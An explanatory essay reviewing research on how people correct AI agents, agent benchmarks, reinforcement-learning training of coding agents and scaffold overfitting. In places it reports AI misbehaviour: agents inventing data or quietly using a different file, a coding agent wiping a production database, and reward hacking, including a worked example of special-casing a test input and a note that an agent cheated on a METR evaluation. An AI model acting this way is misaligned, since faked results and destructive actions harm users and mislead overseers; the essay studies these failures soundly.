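Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used a language model to label 249,834 chats from Anthropic's Claude.ai website, excluding its agent products. In 49.7% of the chats, something got in the user's way, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of those cases, or about 39% of all chats. Most often they corrected the model or supplied what was missing, and less often they reworded the request. When they challenged the model's reasoning, the exchange ended productively 81.5% of the time.

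People used the model's output unchanged in only 21% of chats about trivial tasks and 13% of those with the highest stakes, which were also nearly twice as long. But users caused some of the problems they fixed. In 42% of the chats with a problem, the user made a vague request and the model misread it. The same person would presumably give an agent a vague request too.

People also correct coding agents often when they watch them work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. Across all the coding agents in the data, only 59% of the code they wrote ended up in the developers' saved changes. Even so, 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 for success, again as judged by a language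 model. Because these sessions include the developers' corrections, they are weak evidence of what the agents would have delivered unsupervised.

People seem to be supplying less help. *SWE-Together* (2026) turned real coding sessions into repeatable tests with a simulated user and found that more capable agents needed less correction.

### What expert feedback adds

Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, measured the effect of human help more directly. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 322 simple, clearly described jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, graded the agents' work and explained what was wrong. Agents that failed could then try again with the feedback.

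One round of expert feedback raised Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate from 39.8% to 51.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 19.9% to 32.3%, and GPT-5's from 19.6% to 33.5%. Of the failed jobs that agents retried, between 18% and 23% succeeded. Some of these might have succeeded on a second attempt without feedback, so the experts may not account for the whole gain. The experts also gave more precise feedback than most chat users would, since they commented on every criterion. Even with this help, the best model failed about half of the jobs.

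*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and agents did the same 16 tasks, which included analysing data, writing and designing a logo. The study covered 48 recorded sessions by professionals and 64 by agents. The agents took at least 88% less time and cost at least 90% less, but their work was worse. Some invented data to produce a plausible result. Others couldn't read a file they had been given and found a different one instead. When Claude couldn't read a file or link, some Claude.ai users pasted the text into the chat.

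The professionals could use AI tools too. Those who used AI for parts of their usual process worked 24.3% faster, while those who handed whole tasks over to it worked 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. They chose how to use AI, so differences between the people or the tasks may explain some of the gap in speed. The agents also date from 2025, and the work of newer ones probably needs less debugging.

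### Missing background and unclear goals

A chat user who has worked somewhere for years brings a lot of knowledge to each request. METR designs its agent tests not to need such knowledge. Its guide to time horizons describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little or no background could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might be much quicker. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a program can't score. METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs, and in its original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks.

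Users often don't know everything that a task requires. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 of the *SWE-chat* sessions and found that 56% of first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. An agent could have worked out about half of the useful later additions from the project itself.

One example is an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

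Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that an agent could discover by reading the files or running the code. The first instruction covered at most two of them. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64.1% of the tasks when it had the full requirements and 10.9% on its first try with the partial instruction. It then got up to three more tries, with a simulated user reporting a problem after each failure, and reached 29.7%. Kimi K3 improved much more, from 21.9% to 59.4%, and completed 75.0% when it had the full requirements.

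These gaps are larger than in most real requests, so the drop probably overstates the everyday problem. But the agent could have found the missing information. In 21 of 100 failed runs that the researchers read, the agent's own test had shown the fault, but the agent never fixed it. Having the agent write a plan first didn't raise the completion rate of any of the three models tested.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

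An agent can also meet the stated goal but miss unstated standards. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff read 15 of its submissions and found none ready to use. They estimated that the four that passed the tests needed an average of 26 more minutes of work each, compared with 1.3 hours for a developer to do a typical task from scratch.

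The most common faults in the four submissions that passed were missing tests, missing documentation and bad formatting. A chat user could get many of these fixed with one line, such as "you forgot to add documentation", but most submissions had several and the agent had nobody to point them out.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger study, in which four maintainers, who decide what goes into their projects, reviewed 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers came from three projects and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human changes that the projects had adopted. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage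 points lower under review than under the tests.

Some rejected changes were only badly written, but others didn't solve the problem or broke other code. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because they had only one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller now.

### Whether agents ask

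An agent that lacks information can ask for it, but Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. That rate could be right if most requests were clear. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested agents on unclear requests. They removed or muddled three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one task, the agent had to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races, but the request didn't define "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the missing facts.

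The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, had to ask | Software, all facts given | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

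The scoring is harsh, because an agent that obtained three of four facts still failed. But the agents also missed many facts: on the database tasks, Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing facts and GPT-5.3-Codex 14%. Asking more questions isn't enough, since nearly two-thirds of Gemini's questions on those tasks were irrelevant.

Many of the gaps only became apparent during the work. Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing facts when it could look at the database, but 11% when it had just the task description. A chat user can answer questions as they come up, while someone who gives an agent a task and leaves can answer only those it asks at the start.

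Questions at the start still help greatly, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Clar*. They based 100 software projects on Upwork jobs that had each paid at least $4,000, with a model playing the client. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects without contacting the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. The figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after asking questions. Scores without contact were low partly because the benchmark withheld details that nobody could reliably guess, including what inputs and outputs the software should have.

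The *SWE-Clar* agents were told to ask questions, which may be why they did much better than those in *HiL-Bench*. Agents can also learn when to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model that then asked better questions and solved more tasks, including kinds of tasks it hadn't trained on. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026), also trained for this, asked before answering 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask 84% of the time.

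### Wrong answers and wrong actions

A model can do far more harm as an agent than in a chat, even if it is equally accurate in both. Suppose a model handles a shop's refund requests and gets 90% of them right. Each correct decision saves the shop $10, and each wrong refund or double charge costs it $200. In a chat, an employee reads the model's suggestions and ignores the bad ones, so 100 requests save $900, less the cost of the employee's time. An agent that acts on every decision saves the same $900 but causes $2,000 of damage.

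In general, if a correct action is worth V, a wrong one costs L, and the model is right with probability p, the average result is:

pV − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if p is greater than L / (V + L). For the refunds, the agent has to be right more than 95% of the time to break even. At 90%, which is accurate enough for a useful chatbot, this agent would lose money on average.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites a 2025 case in which a coding agent from Replit wiped a live production database. A chatbot could have suggested the same command, but somebody would have had to copy and run it.

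Human approval reduces the risk from a wrong action without removing it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident when they missed defects as when they caught them.

Approval also costs money. Yi and colleagues give a formula for when human help is worth paying for. If help raises the cost from c₁ to c₂ and the success rate from s₁ to s₂, the job must be worth at least:

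V* = (c₂ − c₁) / (s₂ − s₁)

Feedback raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate by 11.5 points. If an expert's review cost $20, it would pay for itself only on jobs worth more than about $174. The formula behind this threshold leaves out the damage from failures. If that damage is added to the job's value, help becomes worthwhile on much smaller jobs when mistakes are expensive.

An agent can cost more when it does most of the work alone. In *SWE-chat*, the median cost per 100 lines kept was $2.71 in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the code and $0.92 in sessions where the developer and the agent both wrote some. The difference remained after Baumann and colleagues adjusted for the type of request and project, though the tasks could still have differed in other ways.

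Limiting an agent's permissions is the obvious protection, but it removes much of the reason for having one. The tennis secretary could let hers read the membership list and write drafts but not send email. That would protect her from the debt collector's letter, but she would again have to read every draft. Similarly, if a company requires a person to approve each refund, the agent can work no faster than that person. If the company removes the approval step, it has to accept the cost of the agent's mistakes. Many businesses therefore had good reason to keep a model in a chat window even when it could already do most of the job.

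## How training favoured answering over acting

Early chat models also had very little training in the work agents do. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, most of which is finished work. For example, someone who fixes a bug usually publishes the fix without describing the hour they spent looking in the wrong file.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026), which describes a way of training coding agents, gives the example of pull requests, in which developers propose changes to a project. A pull request shows which lines changed, but not how the developer found them, what else they read, or how they revised the code after a failed test. A model can learn what a good fix looks like from a pull request, but not what to do after an error message.

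In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) tested how much records of agents at work matter. They gave one of NVIDIA's open models an extra 100 billion tokens of training, mostly on code repositories and pull requests, then used the same method to train versions with and without this extra stage to work as agents. The model scored 59.7% on SWE-bench Verified without the extra stage, 60.5% with it, and 63.5% when the extra data also included a small share of agent records. The differences are small, but all three versions saw agent records in the final stage, so the test may understate their value.

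After pre-training, developers usually train a chat model on people's preferences between replies. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they normally collect a preference only for the last message in a conversation. A rater can reward a clear answer this way but doesn't see what the model would do if its advice failed. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes how researchers later extended these methods to whole conversations.

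Training on single answers can make a model worse at trying again. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with one attempt at each, then gave it five attempts, telling it only to try again. In about 70% of the cases where every attempt failed, it gave the same wrong answer all five times.

The likely reason is that this training concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers. If a model ignores the feedback and gives answer y with probability q(y), the chance that two attempts match is the sum of q(y)² over all possible answers. That chance is 20% with five equally likely answers, but at least 81% if one answer has a probability of 90%. The habit isn't permanent, since including the "try again" messages in training raised success over several turns by up to 14%.

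### One task, with and without a scaffold

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) compares two ways of having models write missing functions for Django. When answering directly, a model read the whole file and returned the function. When working as an agent in SWE-agent, it got only a description and the file's location, and had ten steps to find where the function belonged, write the code and submit it.

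| Model | Direct answer | Agent with ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| The same model after agent training | 5.8% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| The same model after agent training | 66.6% | 39.6% |

The ordinary 32-billion-parameter model could write most of the functions when asked directly, but rarely did so when working as an agent. Agent training closed over half of that gap without making its direct answers worse. The trained model scored 63.5% when its limit was raised to 75 steps, so its earlier failures had mostly come from running out of steps. The ordinary model might also have done better with 75 steps, but Shibaev and colleagues didn't test that.

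The small model lost most of its ability to answer directly, often because it wrapped its code in an agent's format that the grader couldn't read. Training a model for one use, answering or acting, can therefore make it worse at the other.

### Reinforcement learning on agent tasks

Developers can teach a model to act by having it imitate successful runs. In reinforcement learning, it also learns from its failures. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, used this procedure on bug fixes:

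1. The training software picks a set of bugs, each with a copy of the code and a test suite as the verifier.
2. The model tries each bug ten times in the same scaffold. Its choices are partly random, so the attempts differ.
3. The verifier gives an attempt 1 if the final code passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Very long attempts also lose some of their reward.
4. The software compares each attempt with the other nine at the same bug.
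5. It adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse ones less likely. It then returns to step 1 with the updated model.

The comparison in step 4 gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

A = (R − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If three of the ten attempts succeed and none is too long, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.5 and each failure about −0.65. If all ten succeed or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug.

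Golubev and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model that often wrote commands in the wrong format. They first trained it to imitate 6,548 of its own successful runs, then used reinforcement learning. They used a scaffold modelled on SWE-agent throughout.

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| After imitation | 20.5% | 43.0% |
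| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| After more, with a longer context window | 39.0% | 58.4% |

The longer window may account for part of the last improvement, because the two middle versions had a shorter one in the test. It can't explain the whole 27.6-point gain, since the original model also had the long window. The model also improved from 14.5% to 35.0% on a separate set of recent bugs it hadn't trained on. This is a much larger gain than developers usually get by switching between two scaffolds that both suit a model, though the original model was a very poor agent.

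A stronger model gained less. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B separately in three scaffolds. Its SWE-bench Verified score rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code, and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. These are the best scores from repeated tests during training, so they are probably slightly too high.

After training, the agent in OpenHands reread a file after changing it in 98.1% of runs, up from 73.6%, and looked at an average of 6.9 files before its first edit, up from 3.5. But among runs in which a command failed, the share that still solved the task rose only from 63.9% to 66.8%. The training seems to have taught the model much more about checking its work than about recovering from errors.

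Some of the benefit may come from writing better code fixes rather than choosing better actions. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in the Agentless pipeline, where the model doesn't choose its own steps, also raised scores in agent scaffolds.

### Why long tasks are hard to train on

The model gets one reward for a whole run, however many actions it took. If an agent reads twenty irrelevant files before finding and fixing a bug, training makes all of those actions more likely, including reading the files. If another agent does everything right until a mistake at step 90, training makes its 89 good steps less likely. Good actions should turn up more often in successful runs, but a long task needs many runs for these errors to average out. Golubev and colleagues suggest giving partial rewards, for example for passing some of the tests, or training a second model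 to estimate the value of each step.

Developers can also teach a model bad habits by leaving runs out of training. Some discard runs that exceed the context window, hoping to make the rewards less noisy. Golubev and colleagues warn that in these runs the agent is often stuck in a loop. If they are discarded, the model is never penalised for looping and may loop more.

The runs are also slow, averaging 15 minutes for Du and colleagues in OpenHands. Eight attempts at each of 2,699 tasks, repeated three times, comes to about 65,000 runs, which would take nearly two years one after another. Developers run many at once, but the training software still spent 41% of its time waiting for new runs in OpenHands and 66% in Claude Code. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with several thousand isolated computing environments open at any moment.

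Good training tasks are also scarce. Du and colleagues kept only 2,699 of 36,884 candidate tasks, partly because they rejected those that were too easy or too hard. In a random sample without this screening, another model had failed all four attempts at 72.7% of the tasks and succeeded in all four at 13.4%. Training on that sample didn't improve the agent. As a model gets better, more of its tasks become too easy to teach it anything.

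Bug fixes come with tests, but a physics paper or a tactful email has no comparable verifier, so developers may score it with a model that predicts what people would prefer. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the scores from such a model kept rising during training, while scores on a separate evaluation first improved and then fell. This happened with training on whole conversations as well as on single replies, so longer training tasks don't make up for a bad scoring model. The shortage of good verifiers is probably one reason agents have improved so much at programming but are still poor at open-ended research.

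### Faster progress since 2024

Agents' time horizons have grown faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the trend, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, down from about 7, which means growing tenfold each year instead of roughly threefold. The essay attributes this to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had used only a small share of their computing power, so they could multiply that share many times over without their total costs rising any faster than before.

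If this is right, growth should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing budget, which the essay predicted for 2026 or 2027. Growth hadn't slowed by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was still about 3.6 months. The explanation could still be right, because companies may have had more room to expand than the essay assumed.

Toby Ord has offered another explanation, arguing that models improved mainly by using more inference compute. The two explanations overlap, since reinforcement learning also taught models to make good use of long reasoning. The change may also reflect METR's choice of tasks, which are mostly in software, an area AI companies have worked especially hard on. But the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. This makes METR's choice of tasks a less likely explanation,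 but it also suggests that training on agent tasks wasn't the only cause.

Measurement error may have exaggerated the acceleration. One commenter on the essay noted that the 80% horizons grew quickly until OpenAI's o3 and then returned to roughly their earlier pace, while the 50% horizons did not slow. Reinforcement learning was probably a major cause of the acceleration, since the controlled experiments show that it can greatly improve an agent and the timing fits. But those experiments can't show how much of the progress in leading models came from training on agent tasks rather than from training on reasoning problems or better pre-training.

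### Training a model inside its own scaffold

A model trained in the scaffold it will later use can learn that scaffold's tool names, its call format and what the record looks like after compaction. The developer can also change the scaffold to suit the model. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic does both, but acknowledge that their data can't show whether Anthropic benefits.

OpenAI has been fairly open about doing this. Its *Introducing upgrades to Codex* describes GPT-5-Codex as "purpose-built" for its Codex products and recommends it only for coding in Codex or similar environments. *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* says OpenAI used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, in which the model learned to keep running tests until they passed. Gabriel Chua of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that Codex models are "trained in the presence of the harness", including its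 tools and compaction.

The danger is that the model learns the scaffold's conventions too well. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared open models before and after training on records of agents' runs. SWE-Lego and Nebius had learned from runs in OpenHands, and Nex-N1 from runs in several formats. These are their scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
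|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, based on Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Nex-N1, based on Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius, based on Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

Thangarajah and colleagues emphasise how much the trained models' scores vary between scaffolds. SWE-Lego scored very poorly in OpenCode because it wrote tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read. But Qwen3-32B, which had none of this training, also scored nearly three-quarters lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, so the scaffold explains some of the variation. The trained models' developers also reported the OpenHands scores themselves. When a fourth trained model, SERA, is included, training raised the score in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and scaffold. Most of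 what the models learned was therefore useful in other scaffolds, though less useful than in the original one.

Du and colleagues found a similar pattern with KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev. Compared with the model it was based on, it scored 3.4 points higher in Claude Code, the scaffold its developers report results for, and 4.2 points higher in OpenCode, but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands.

Developers now try to prevent this by varying the scaffold during training. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls the problem "format overfitting" and describes training with several ways of calling tools. Nex-N1 still had large drops despite varied training, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its model performs well across scaffolds and credits the diversity of its training data. Singhal and colleagues also trained on records from more than ten scaffolds, and their larger model improved in every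 scaffold they tested.

Habits from chat can also persist in an agent. In METR's Codex runs, GPT-5 had no user to talk to but still made offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." METR's researcher thought the model hadn't detected that it was in an automated test, and that the lack of a user might have put it in a situation it hadn't been trained for. The researcher doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double GPT-5's time horizon.

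### Satisfying the verifier instead of the task

In the bug-fixing procedure, every successful attempt gets the same reward, however it succeeded. Suppose two of the three successes fixed the username bug properly, while the third added a line rejecting only "alice" plus a newline, the exact text in the test. Training makes all three more likely. If the trick always works and an honest attempt works two times in nine, the model will tend to use the trick more and more.

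Researchers call this reward hacking, and *Multi-step SWE* (2026) cites earlier work that found it in leading models. The benchmark's graders are designed to prevent several forms of it. One task is to write a program that works out the layout of a web page. A program could get one property right for most elements by always giving the most common value, so the grader gives credit for an element only if all its values are correct. During training, Du and colleagues restrict the agent's internet access and hide the project's history, where the agent might find the published fix.

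A model can pass a test undeservedly without gaming it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven tests it was asked for but put them in a new file instead of the required one. The grader passed it anyway. The grader was weak, but there was no good evidence that the agent had tried to exploit it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) makes deliberate exploitation easier to detect by planting shortcuts in 89 command-line tasks and automatically recording when an agent uses one.

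Cheating also makes an agent's ability hard to measure, as METR found when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

Even an honest agent can learn a bad habit from pass-or-fail rewards. Golubev and colleagues point out that their training encourages an agent to submit a fix "at any cost", because a wrong fix scores no worse than admitting that it has none. Any fix is therefore worth submitting, however unlikely it is to be right, unlike in the refund example, where wrong actions were expensive.
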